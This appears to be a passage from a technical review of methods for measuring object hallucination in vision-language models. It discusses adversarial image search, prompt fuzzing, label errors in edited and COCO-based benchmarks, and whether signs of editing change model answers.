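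The rates are also per photograph, not per generated image. GHOST generated 31,081 images to get its 2,816 successes against Qwen2.5-VL, so about 9% of the images succeeded. The rate per photograph was higher, at 29.9%, because GHOST could make several attempts at each one.

More attempts can raise the figure much further. If a model errs on a share $p$ of images, and a search tries $k$ independent candidates for each scene, it will find at least one failure in a share

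$$1-(1-p)^k$$

of the scenes. With an error rate of 2% and 100 candidates, that is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A model with an error rate of 5% would fail in 99.4% of scenes and one with 10% in practically all of them, so the search would barely register that one model makes twice as many errors as the other.

In practice, candidate images of the same scene are not independent, because a model that does not hallucinate on one version of a picture will probably not hallucinate on similar ones. A blind search is therefore less productive than the formula suggests. A guided search like GHOST can be more productive because it steers every candidate towards a failure.

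The photographs the team dropped provide the closest thing to an ordinary error rate in these results. Qwen2.5-VL answered yes on 577 of the 10,000 original photographs, or 5.8%, and LLaVA-1.6 on 12.1%. Even these rates may be too high, because COCO's labels miss some objects.

The success rate also depends on the search settings. A smaller test on four objects used random photographs, allowed larger changes and stopped at a probability of 0.6. Its success rate against Qwen2.5-VL was 39%, compared with 32% for the same four objects in the main experiment, even though the starting photographs were less related to the objects.

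### Hallucination or reasonable misreading?

A model that mistakes a banana stem for a blade gives a false yes, but this error differs from inferring a keyboard from a monitor. The model has misread something in the picture and may not have relied on what usually appears in such scenes.

GHOST's published examples include both kinds of cue. One edit changed a toothbrush until Qwen2.5-VL described it as having a handle and a blade. Another changed a kitchen so that the model reported a steering wheel and concluded that the image showed the inside of a boat. The second answer draws on context, though the label is debatable, because a photograph taken inside a boat arguably shows a boat.

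To check that the objects were absent, 40 people looked at a sample of successful pictures. They said the object was there in 13.7% of votes on pictures made for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.0% for LLaVA-1.6, compared with 91.2% for generated pictures that did contain the object. A noticeable minority of the "hallucinations" may therefore be correct answers. This check did not include pictures made for GLM-4.1V-Thinking, where the weaker penalty raises more concern that the object is actually present.

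A stricter filter also lowers the success rate. Yazdan Parast and colleagues repeated the test on five objects with four detectors, discarding a picture if any detector was at least 50% confident that it contained the object. The success rate was 22.7%, compared with 31.8% for the same objects in the main experiment, which used OWLv2 alone.

Images made to mislead one model often mislead others. GPT-4o wrongly answered yes for 66.5% of the images made for Qwen2.5-VL, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 58.6% and LLaVA-1.6 for 62.2%. LLaVA-1.6 had answered yes for only 12.1% of the original photographs, so the added cues had an effect. But these results don't show what kind of error the models are making, because a stem that really looks like a knife should mislead several models too.

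Many of these cases are probably better described as misreadings. They still show a weakness, since most people can tell the stem from a knife, but they are poor evidence that models rely on co-occurrence. Asking the model to outline the knife would help distinguish the two explanations. An outline around the stem would mean the model had misread it, while an outline around an empty part of the table would make context a more likely explanation.

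### Confirming failures on real photographs

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, use generated pictures only as search queries and count failures on real photographs. For each of 380 object types, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. One version of the method, DASH-LLM, searches with these descriptions. The other, DASH-OPT, turns each description into a picture and adjusts the generator's inputs to minimise

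$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{Yes}) \;-\; \log\bigl(1-p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object})\bigr),$$

which favours pictures where the tested model says yes and an object detector finds nothing.

Each query retrieves the 20 most similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images. DASH keeps a photograph if the model's answer is yes and the detector's confidence is at most 0.1, a much stricter limit than GHOST's 0.5. It then retrieves 50 similar photographs for each one it kept, removes near-duplicates and applies the same checks. This second round shows whether the error is isolated or extends to a whole type of picture.

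In tests of PaliGemma (a small model from 2024) and two versions of LLaVA-1.6, DASH found about 950,000 photographs on which a model failed, grouped into more than 19,000 clusters. DASH-OPT found nearly twice as many as DASH-LLM, so feedback from the tested model made the search more productive.

Some clusters fit the co-occurrence account. PaliGemma answered yes when asked about a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of mountainsides with no birds. Augustin and colleagues suspect that the name is part of the reason, since several peaks are called Ptarmigan. Other clusters are harder to explain, such as the pictures of cartoon frogs in which LLaVA-1.6 reported a dam. Failures were much easier to find for rare objects than for common ones.

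The labels hold up fairly well. Augustin and colleagues checked ten photographs per object from PaliGemma's DASH-OPT results and found that 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. They also checked the 137 POPE questions on which PaliGemma's "yes" had been counted as wrong. The object was present in 25.5% of these, and another 22.6% were ambiguous.

The failures carried over to other models less often than GHOST's did. On average, Qwen2-VL-72B answered yes for 18% of the photographs and Llama 3.2-VL-11B for 11%. The wording of the question also affected the answers. The search used the question "Can you see a ptarmigan in this image?" Over 11 other wordings, the two LLaVA versions still answered yes about 80% of the time. PaliGemma averaged 72%, but only 31% on "Is ptarmigan in the image?", which resembles a question from its training. A failure that seems to come from a type of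 picture can therefore come partly from the phrasing of the question.

Yazdan Parast and colleagues compare GHOST's 29% success rate on Qwen2.5-VL with 0.1% for DASH, but the two rates measure different things. GHOST alters each photograph to make it mislead the model, while DASH searches for existing photographs that already do. The researchers could not search ReLAION-5B, so they ran DASH on COCO and divided the number of failures by all 118,000 photographs there.

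Augustin and colleagues also built a fixed benchmark, DASH-B, from photographs that had misled both Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B. Two people confirmed that the object was absent from each of the 1,341 photographs, and the team added a similar number that do contain it. The table shows how often four other models, from 2024 and early 2025, gave a false yes:

| Model | False yes on POPE (%) | False yes on DASH-B (%) |
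|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-2-3B | 2.7 | 59.1 |
| Ovis2-8B | 5.1 | 55.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 4.2 | 39.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.3 | 23.3 |

The gap shows that a low false-yes rate on POPE doesn't rule out serious failures elsewhere. But every photograph without the object was chosen because it had misled two other models, so 59% isn't PaliGemma-2-3B's false-yes rate on photographs in general.

### Training on the failures

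Both teams tried to fix the errors by training on them. Yazdan Parast and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 1,500 of GHOST's misleading pictures and 1,500 generated pictures that contained the object. Using generated pictures for both answers stopped the model from learning to answer no to every generated picture. The model's POPE score rose from 88.7 to 93.2. However, they used only POPE's random setting, which tests co-occurrence least, and chose the training configuration that did best on POPE. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 3.8% to 2.9%, but this difference of nine captions in 1,000 could be due to chance.

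Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on DASH photographs, leaving out those in DASH-B. Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 68.0% on DASH-B and from 93.2% to 95.4% on AMBER's existence questions, but fell from 87.2% to 86.4% on POPE. Training on the failures seems to help most with similar failures, and there is little evidence of a broader benefit.

### Searching for harmful changes to the image and question

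Zhou and colleagues, who built the UniHall benchmark, also developed a search method for *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing*. Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many altered inputs to see which ones break it. This method alters both the image and the question. It can add stickers, logos or text around the image, change its style, or supply several degraded copies. It can also pad the question with irrelevant text, complicate its grammar, mention a misleading object and then deny it, or cite a supposed authority.

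The search looks for the most damaging combination for each type of question, using 20% of the benchmark. In one version, it creates 1,024 combinations and tries each on four questions. It then runs 16 more trials, each time picking the combination $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average hallucination score so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the search has tried that combination, and $t$ is the current round. The second term favours combinations with few trials. Finally, the search runs the top three on all the questions set aside for it and keeps the one that causes the most hallucination.

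With only four questions, a combination can look unusually harmful by luck. If each of the 1,024 combinations caused errors on 25% of questions, about four of them would still cause errors on all four. The final comparison corrects for much of this, and applying the winning combination to questions outside the 20% tests it fairly.

Fuzzing raised the overall hallucination rate from 29.8% to 36.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.2% to 34.2% for GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. These figures include factual errors and failures to refuse unanswerable questions, and Zhou and colleagues report that the models remained relatively accurate on object questions. On unaltered existence questions, the rate was 14.5% for GPT-5.2 and 22.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

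The altered prompts were also about 17 times as long on average, so the increase can't be attributed to the images. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash correctly said that a picture had no car, then changed its answer after the search altered both the picture's style and the question. Testing the image and text changes separately would show which was responsible.

### From a failure to a failure rate

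A single confirmed false yes proves that a model can fail in that way. If the same error occurs with similar pictures, other wordings and other models, it is probably part of a pattern. The search can't show how common the error is, because it keeps the failures and discards most of the pictures the model got right.

Estimating that requires a fresh random sample. For the ptarmigan error, researchers could define the pattern as "a mountainside with no birds", then draw photographs at random from all those that fit, whether or not a model had failed on them. People would check that the photographs contained no ptarmigan, and the model would answer a question the researchers had worded in advance. If it gave a false yes on 40 of 200 photographs, the estimated error rate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

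The effect on overall reliability also depends on how often the situation comes up. If one question in 1,000 asked about a ptarmigan on an empty mountainside, a 20% error rate on those questions would add only 0.02 percentage points to the model's overall error rate.

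## Checking that the label is true after an edit

A removal test labels an object absent because the edit was meant to remove it. If part of a keyboard remains in the image, the test counts a model's correct report of the keyboard as a false yes.

Some of the images that Moon and colleagues repaired or rejected for BEAF show how this happens. In one, the tool erased only some of the carrots, so the label is plainly false. The label is also false when a cat's tail is left behind, since most people would say that the picture still has a cat in it. In another image, the tool removed a person but left the edge of an arm. In another, it removed a motorcycle but left its shadow, which makes the label debatable. No motorcycle is visible, but anyone who noticed the shadow would have good reason to think one was there.

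Insertions fail in the opposite direction. If the octopus on the desk is so small or malformed that nobody would recognise it, "no" is a fair answer, but the test counts it as a false no. A swap can fail in both directions at once. If the cow that replaces a zebra still looks like a zebra, the test counts two errors for a model that reports a zebra and no cow, though both answers may be correct.

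### What the automatic checks measure

After people had sorted and repaired the BEAF images, Moon and colleagues ran an object detector, Faster R-CNN, on them. It did not find the removed object in 95.96% of cases. The remaining 4% would be about 70 of the 1,727 edited images. Some of those may still contain traces of the object, and in others the detector may be wrong.

They also used CLIP to score how well the object's area of the image matches the text "a photo of" that object. The average score fell from 53.7 before the edits to 47.9 after them. This drop is hard to interpret without the scores of similar patches that never contained the object. If those patches also score about 48, the removals are as good as they could be, but if they score 30, the edits have left traces of the object.

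The change in score also varies widely between images, which the average doesn't show. In the ten worst cases, most of which removed a person, the score seems to have gone up, in several by more than ten points. Faster R-CNN found no person in these edited images, and Moon and colleagues conclude that CLIP itself often hallucinates people.

MERLIM is too big to inspect easily by hand, so Villa and colleagues used two automatic rules. The first is that the YOLOv7 object detector must not draw a box in the edited image whose IoU with the removed object's box is above 0.7. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

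This rule is weak because an image can pass with much of the object still visible. Suppose an edit erases only the left half of a sofa and the detector draws a box around the right half. That box covers 50% of the original one, so the IoU is 0.5 and the image passes. A leftover could fill nearly 70% of the original box and still pass. Leftovers that big are presumably rare, but smaller ones, such as a tail or a racquet handle, would always pass.

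The rule also covers only the spot where the object was. MERLIM's test for hidden hallucinations requires the erased object to be the only one of its kind in the image, and it relies on the dataset's labels to establish this. If the annotators missed a second chair at the back of the room, the image still passes, and a model that correctly lists the remaining chair gets a lower precision score.

The second rule requires the edited image and the original to have a cosine similarity above 0.7, computed from the features of an image network called ResNet50. This helps rule out edits that changed too much, but it can't confirm that the object is gone, because an edit that changed nothing would score 1, the maximum.

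Villa and colleagues also used another detector, Mask R-CNN, to look for objects that the inpainting might have added. Of the boxes it drew in the edited images with at least 50% confidence, 0.7%, or 3,290 boxes, had no good match in the original. If each was in a different image, about one in ten of the 31,373 edited images would have a new detection. Many of these detections are probably noise, but a percentage of boxes makes the problem look smaller than a percentage of images would.

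### Checks that share the model's weaknesses

A detector can verify an image's label only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model under test. But if an edit leaves a small piece of a keyboard behind and both the detector and the model miss it, the false-yes rate is unaffected even though the label is wrong. If the detector misses the piece and the model sees it, the test wrongly records a hallucination. This should happen more often as models improve. A current vision-language model may well recognise fragments that Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015, can't.

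Detectors also learn from ordinary photographs, so they may rely on context too. A detector might report a keyboard in front of a monitor even after the keyboard has been cleanly removed. If the researchers then discard the image as a failed edit, they lose the kind of picture most likely to mislead the model. Similarly, if a detector can't recognise an octopus inserted on a desk, the researchers will discard that image too. In both cases the remaining images are easier, which makes models look better than they are.

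CLIP has a more direct connection to the models. Moon and colleagues point out that many vision-language models use CLIP's vision encoder. If CLIP finds a person in an empty patch of street, a model built on it may do the same for the same reason. Rejecting every image with a high CLIP score would therefore remove the hallucinations that start in the encoder, and the test would undercount them. BEAF avoids this because people decided which images to keep, and the CLIP scores only describe the result.

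One could calibrate a detector by running it on a few hundred edited images that people have already judged. This would show how often it misses a leftover or reports an object that isn't there. Ideally those people wouldn't know what the edit was meant to do, because knowing that a picture used to contain a motorcycle may lead them to see a motorcycle's shadow in what might otherwise look like a dark patch of road.

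### Checking by hand

Wu and colleagues inspected AutoHallusion's output by hand and report that 92.6% of the questions and answers in successful cases were "correctly evaluated". Successful cases are those in which the pipeline detected a hallucination, so the inspection doesn't show how often edits failed overall. The remaining 7.4% may also include grading mistakes, because GPT-4V-Turbo graded the answers and could misjudge one even when the edit was fine. Both percentages cover all the questions in those cases, including the ones the model got right. If the mistakes are concentrated among the answers counted as wrong, which seems likely, more than 7.4% of the counted errors are false.

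A newer study, *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), used much heavier filtering. It introduced CoSimUE, a benchmark that pairs COCO photographs with altered versions made by FLUX, a diffusion model. For some images, GPT-5 suggested objects that usually appear with those in the photograph, and FLUX redrew the scene from a description that included them. For others, FLUX kept the original description and made small random changes. No instruction specifies what these random changes should be, so someone has to look at the resulting image to label it.

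Each image had to pass three manual checks. The reviewers asked whether the intended change had happened and the correct answer had really flipped, whether the image had visible distortions, and whether the rest of the scene was still consistent with the original. The published figures are:

| Measure | Originals | Generated, before filtering | Generated, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 500 | 5,000 | 502 |
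| FID | 0.0 | 123.8 | 67.3 |
| Artifact rate (%) | 0.0 | 37.3 | 2.4 |
| Distinguishability (%) | 0.0 | 74.8 | 57.6 |

FID is the Fréchet Inception Distance from the originals. The artifact rate is the share of images with visible defects, and distinguishability is how often human judges correctly told edited images from originals. If the judges saw equal numbers of each, guessing would give 50%, so the zero for the originals must be a placeholder.

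The number of candidates is uncertain. The table lists 5,000, but the text gives 2,000 and a survival rate of 25.10%, which is 502 survivors. With 5,000 candidates, 502 survivors would be a rate of about 10%.

None of these figures shows whether the labels were right. The first manual check tested this, but He and colleagues don't report how many images failed it. The reviewers rejected at least 75% of the candidates, and only 37.3% had visible defects, so at least about 37% must have failed for some other reason, such as a missing edit or a changed background. An automatic pipeline that used FLUX this way without reviewers would produce many bad pairs.

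The study gives no results for the unfiltered images, so readers cannot tell whether the filtering changed the hallucination rate. Running the same models on the rejected images would have taken little extra work and would have shown how much filtering improves a benchmark.

### How many counted errors are label errors

Let $e$ be the share of removals that leave the object recognisable. Let $h$ be the model's rate of "yes" answers on clean removals, which is the true false-yes rate, and let $y$ be its rate of "yes" answers on the failed ones. The test counts all of these answers as hallucinations, so it measures

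$$m=(1-e)\,h+e\,y,$$

and the share of counted errors that are really label errors is $ey/m$.

As an illustration, take $e=7.4\%$, borrowing AutoHallusion's figure even though it measures something slightly different. Suppose the model says yes to 95% of the failed removals and 5% of the clean ones. Then

$$m = 0.926\times 5\% + 0.074\times 95\% \approx 11.7\%.$$

The measured rate is more than twice the true one, and about 60% of the counted errors are correct answers. Here is the same calculation for better and worse models:

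| True false-yes rate (%) | Measured rate (%) | Counted errors that are label errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.3 | 13 |
| 20 | 25.6 | 28 |
| 5 | 11.7 | 60 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 88 |

Bad labels hardly affect the score of a model that hallucinates half the time, so the BEAF results for 2023 models are fairly reliable. LLaVA-1.5-13B gave a false yes on 72.2% of the edited images, and even if every image flagged by Faster R-CNN contains a leftover, those images explain only about 4 of the 72 points. But the label errors remain as models improve, so they account for a growing share of the measured false yeses, and even a model that never hallucinated would have a false-yes rate of 7%.

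Leftovers can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one model detects every leftover and hallucinates on 1% of clean images. Its measured rate is 8.3%. A second model hallucinates on 3% of clean images but detects only half the leftovers, so its measured rate is 6.5%, which is better than the first model's even though it hallucinates three times as often on clean images.

Models from 2025 are already in the range where this matters. CoSimUE's questions come in pairs with one "yes" and one "no" as the correct answers, so it's possible to work out both kinds of error from the published scores. If $P$ is the percentage of pairs with both answers right, $S$ the percentage with the same answer twice, and $Y$ the overall percentage of yes answers, the false-yes rate is $Y+50-P-S/2$ and the false-no rate is $150-Y-P-S/2$. Rounded to whole numbers, this gives:

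| Model | Right on both (%) | False yes (%) | False no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 85 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 78 | 18 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 73 | 20 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 20 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 | 29 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60 | 29 | 14 |

The questions also cover attributes and counts, so these rates don't measure only object hallucination. If one in twenty of the "no" labels were still wrong after screening, and the models answered those questions correctly, the wrong labels would account for about half of GLM-4.5's false yeses but only a sixth of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The scores also have problems. For LLaVA-1.5, the pairs with two right answers and the pairs with identical answers add up to 102%, although no pair can be in both groups.

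One can correct for this by having people check a sample of edits to estimate $e$, then solving the formula for $h$. The sample has to be large for the correction to be precise. In the example above, a random sample of 200 edits would put $e$ somewhere between about 4% and 11%, so the true false-yes rate could be anything from 1% to 8%.

It is more efficient to check only the images on which the model said yes. In the example, that means checking about 117 of every 1,000 removals, of which 46 would be real hallucinations. Dividing 46 by 1,000 gives 4.6%, slightly below the true 5% because the failed edits are still in the denominator. The researchers would have to repeat the check for each new model, but only on images that nobody has checked yet.

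### Errors that come with the photographs

Even a perfect edit can have a wrong label if the original photograph's label was wrong. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, measured this for the 500 COCO photographs in POPE. Two people went through the images again and agreed on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous. The percentages below show what they found:

| POPE's label | Wrong (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
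|---|---|---|
| Yes | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| No, random objects | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| No, popular objects | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| No, adversarial objects | 2.2 | 7.3 |

The wrong "yes" labels mostly came from lookalikes, such as a scooter labeled as a motorcycle in COCO or parsley labeled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels came from objects that are easy to miss, including people in the background and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions. For instance, COCO's annotators were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a bear.

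Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025. These are five of them, averaged over POPE's three settings. The error rates follow from the published counts:

| Model | F1 rank, old → new | False no (%), old → new | False yes (%), old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1 → 10 | 6.5 → 1.0 | 14.4 → 13.9 |
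| Ovis2-4B | 3 → 1 | 13.7 → 4.7 | 5.7 → 5.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 7 → 16 | 8.8 → 4.0 | 13.2 → 13.7 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 12 → 2 | 16.9 → 6.6 | 4.3 → 3.9 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 14 → 4 | 20.3 → 9.9 | 2.7 → 2.9 |

The false-no rates fall by at least half, because many of the objects that the models "missed" were absent or debatable. Models that readily say yes had been getting credit for agreeing with the bad labels, and they dropped in the ranking when they lost that credit.

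The average false-yes rates barely move because two changes cancel out. On random objects, the number of false yeses nearly doubles for most models, from 24 to 49 for Ovis2-4B, because calling a scooter a motorcycle now counts as an error. On adversarial objects, the number falls slightly because some objects labeled absent were actually in the images.

Label errors affect POPE's main evidence for a co-occurrence effect, that models give more false yeses on objects that are common or that fit the scene. With the old labels, InternVL2.5-26B had a false-yes rate of 4.0% on random objects and 19.7% on the two harder settings combined. With the corrected labels, the rates are 6.9% and 17.6%. The gap is still large, but about a third smaller. For InternVL2.5-78B and the two larger Ovis2 models, the gap shrinks by between 37% and 46%. So the effect is real for these models, but bad labels had exaggerated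 it, because an object that usually appears in a scene is also more likely to be in the picture without a label.

*SpecLook* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) had a newer small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answer POPE questions from the whole image. It accepted an answer without a closer look if the model was at least 98% confident and had not picked out a region to zoom in on. By POPE's labels, 234 of the accepted answers were wrong. RePOPE's labels make 137 of those answers correct and exclude another 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 errors. Fewer than a quarter of the recorded errors are clearly the model's fault. That share would probably be higher among less confident answers, since a very confident disagreement with a label often means the label is wrong. Some of the 234 may also be repeats, because all three POPE settings use the same questions about present objects.

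RePOPE corrects labels only in the COCO part of POPE, so Chen and colleagues used its corrections for that part but had to rely on the original labels for the other two collections.

Edited versions of COCO photographs can inherit both kinds of mistake. If COCO's annotators missed a person in the background, BEAF's removal tool has no box for that person, who will remain in an image that should contain no people unless a reviewer notices. If an erased object labeled as a motorcycle was actually a scooter, a model that correctly says there is no motorcycle both before and after the edit is scored as showing Stubbornness. Shikra and InstructBLIP-7B denied the presence of 15% to 16% of the objects in the original images, so correcting the labels could help these models most. Their published True Understanding scores may be somewhat too low.

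## Whether signs of editing change the answer

An editor can remove a keyboard completely, so that the label "no keyboard" is true, and still leave traces, such as a patch of desk that looks too smooth or a change in pixel statistics that nobody can see. If these traces affect the model's answer, its score reflects the editing as well as the missing keyboard.

Signs of editing affect a hallucination score only if they change the model's answers about objects. The model's features may distinguish altered images from ordinary photographs, and the model may be able to report that something is wrong with an image, but neither implies that its answers about objects will change. Its features could reflect the smooth patch left by an edit while it still answers correctly, or its answer could change even though it reports no defect in the picture.

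### What an overlapping plot leaves out

Tu and colleagues made synthetic counterparts of 1,004 photographs to support the use of generated images in ODE. They ran both sets through CLIP, reduced the features to two dimensions and plotted them. The two sets overlapped in the plot, and the team concluded that synthetic images are a workable substitute for photographs.

But a two-dimensional plot discards nearly all of the information in the features. Suppose a feature vector has 512 numbers that vary independently, and that the average of each number differs by 0.2 standard deviations between photographs and generated images. In any two of those dimensions the groups overlap almost completely, and the best dividing line sorts only 56% of the images correctly. Over all 512 dimensions, the small differences add up to a distance of

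$$0.2\times\sqrt{512}\approx 4.5$$

standard deviations between the two averages, and the best dividing plane sorts 98.8% correctly. Real features don't vary independently, so the figures are only an illustration, but they show how two groups can overlap in a plot and still be easy to tell apart.

Distance in a plot like this is also a poor guide to whether a picture is real, because such plots tend to reflect whatever varies most, which is usually the subject of the picture. A photographed kitchen probably differs more from a photographed beach than from a generated kitchen. In a second plot by Tu and colleagues, one set of real photographs forms a separate cluster, while the generated images lie close to another set of real photographs.

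A better test would train a simple classifier on the full features of some images and measure how well it sorts new ones, including images from a generator that wasn't used in training. Detecting generated images is an established task, and *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists several benchmarks for it, such as GenImage. Edited photographs would need a separate test, because most of an inpainted photograph may be unchanged, and a classifier that detects fully generated images might miss one repainted patch.

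### Models that notice more than they report

The SALART-VQA benchmark tests whether models can find visible defects, such as a hand with six fingers. It has 475 images with an obvious defect. Of these, 356 came straight from an image generator, and the other 119 are generated pictures in which an inpainting model repainted a hand, a foot or part of a face. For comparison, it also includes 356 COCO photographs with similar content and the 119 generated pictures before repainting.

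Zhang and colleagues asked 20 models whether each image had an obvious defect. Three follow-up questions asked the model to name the affected region, pick the box around it and choose a description of the defect. Each follow-up included a "none of these" option, which was correct for every comparison image. The generated comparison images received only the follow-ups, because they might have other flaws. Here are six of the models and the human raters:

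| Model | Reports a defect that is there (%) | Reports no defect in a photograph (%) | "None" to all follow-ups, photographs (%) | "None" to all follow-ups, generated images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 50.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 93.3 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 96.6 | 40.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 20.2 |
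| GLM-4.6V | 0.4 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 84.9 |
| Human raters | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.2 |

Most of the models are poor at telling images with defects from ordinary photographs. Gemini 3.1 Pro finds nearly every defect but also reports defects in half of the ordinary photographs. GPT-5.4 raises no false alarms but misses more than 95% of the defects, all of which people found.

The last two columns suggest that some models distinguish photographs from generated images even when they don't report a defect. The follow-up questions include an instruction to choose "none" if the model judges the image to be a real photograph. GPT-5.4 consistently chose "none" for 95.8% of the photographs but only 20.2% of the generated images, although the defect it was asked about was absent from both. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 96.3% and 0.8%.

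The comparison is imperfect because the generated images all show people or animals with a repaintable body part, while the photographs are more varied. Some of the generated images may also have small flaws that justify a different answer. In addition, Claude Opus 4.6 tends to pick an answer regardless of the image. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the image and added the option "no image was provided", the model still chose another answer 67.9% of the time. GPT-5.4 always chose the correct option, so this tendency can't explain its results.

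Asking a model whether a picture looks edited is therefore a weak control. GPT-5.4 would label nearly every image unedited, including many that it seems to treat differently from photographs. SALART-VQA covers only defects that people can see, which careful benchmark builders remove, so it doesn't test whether models respond to traces of editing that people can't see.

### Regenerated photographs and the answer "no"

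In *AIGCs Confuse AI Too*, Gao, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on answers more directly by comparing the photographs in POPE and AMBER with copies regenerated from captions. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate several candidates for each caption. They discarded candidates in which a segmentation program found more or fewer objects than in the photograph, then chose among the rest by visual similarity to the photograph and agreement with its labels.

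LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's random questions fell from 90.0% on photographs to 84.4% on the regenerated images, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 51.2% to 45.2%. Gao and colleagues conclude that generated images make models less confident and more likely to answer no.

It's possible to check this, because half of POPE's questions are about present objects. If $a$ is the accuracy and $y$ the share of "yes" answers,

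$$\text{false-no rate}=1.5-a-y,\qquad \text{false-yes rate}=0.5-a+y.$$

The table gives the resulting percentages for the two best models in the study, both from 2023:

| Model and POPE setting | False no, photographs | False no, regenerated | False yes, photographs | False yes, regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 8.8 | 20.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 8.9 | 20.5 | 18.3 | 16.7 |
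| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 9.1 | 20.7 | 31.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 25.9 | 40.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-VL, popular | 24.9 | 39.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 25.0 | 39.6 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

Nearly all the change is in answers to questions about objects that are present. LLaVA-1.5 denied more than twice as many of these objects, but its false-yes rate barely changed, and Qwen-VL's rose slightly.

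A general tendency to answer "no" should have lowered the false-yes rate much more. Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever its evidence for an object passes a threshold, and that this evidence is normally distributed with the same spread for present and absent objects. A threshold high enough to raise LLaVA-1.5's false-no rate from 9.1% to 20.7% on the adversarial questions would also cut its false-yes rate from 31.5% to about 16%, but the actual rate was 29.9%.

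A simpler explanation is that some objects got lost in regeneration. If the caption leaves out a fork, or Stable Diffusion draws it as a grey smear, then "no" is a reasonable answer to a question about a fork, but the test counts it as a false no. Not many objects would have to disappear. Suppose a share $x$ of the present objects was lost, and LLaVA-1.5 said yes to those as rarely as it does to other absent objects. For the random questions,

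$$(1-x)\times 91.2\% + x\times 10.8\% = 79.5\%,$$

which gives $x\approx 14.5\%$. Losing one listed object in seven would therefore account for the whole rise in false noes.

The segmentation filter should have caught many such losses, but it can miss a small object in the photograph or accept a malformed one in the copy. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also an old generator, from 2022. A straightforward check would be to have people mark which listed objects they can still recognise in the regenerated images.

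The AMBER results also count against a general lean towards "no" on the regenerated images. All of AMBER's existence questions are about absent objects, so such a lean would raise a model's score. Qwen-VL's score rose from 82.5% to 87.4%, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the lack of questions about present objects. But LLaVA-1.5 fell slightly, from 72.8% to 70.9%, and the original LLaVA fell from 16.2% to 5.5%. The 13B version of MiniGPT-4 fell from 82.8% to 60.2%, so it wrongly answered "yes" more than twice as often.

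Captions also got worse. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR score rose from 7.2% to 12.1%, and its captions mentioned 43.6% of the listed objects, down from 50.8%. The gap remained when the team asked for brief or detailed captions and when they varied the randomness of the model's word choice.

This could be real hallucination, but objects that the generator changed or added could produce the same result, as in ODE. The position of the errors also fits the second explanation. Hallucinated objects were concentrated near the beginning of captions of photographs but spread more evenly through captions of regenerated images. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a continuing influence of the synthetic image, but longer captions also move on to minor details, which the generator is most likely to have made up.

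The POPE and AMBER results show that replacing a photograph with a generated copy can change a model's score substantially, but not that invisible traces of generation caused the change.

### What a lean towards "no" would do to a benchmark

A lean towards "no" could still occur with other models or editing tools, and it would distort removal and insertion tests in opposite directions. Imagine that on images without any traces of editing, a model would say yes to 40% of questions about removed objects and 80% of questions about inserted ones. Now suppose the traces turn one in ten of those yeses into a no:

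| Test | Error it measures | Error rate without traces (%) | Error rate with traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | False yes | 40 | 36 |
| Insertion | False no | 20 | 28 |

If signs of editing make a model lean towards "no", removal tests would underestimate how often it reports objects that were removed, and insertion tests would overestimate how often it overlooks out-of-place objects that were inserted. A lean towards "yes" would have the opposite effect.

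Comparing images edited in the same way removes much of this problem. AutoHallusion does this by comparing pasted objects that fit the scene with pasted objects that don't. BEAF's Indecision score, which counts changed answers about objects that weren't edited, could also help if it counted yes-to-no changes separately from no-to-yes changes.

### Where in the model the shift might arise

Gao and colleagues trace the effect to the mapping network between the vision encoder and the language model. They examined Q-formers, which use a fixed set of learned queries to extract information from the image features, and linear projections, which multiply each feature vector by a matrix. Some models stack several such layers.

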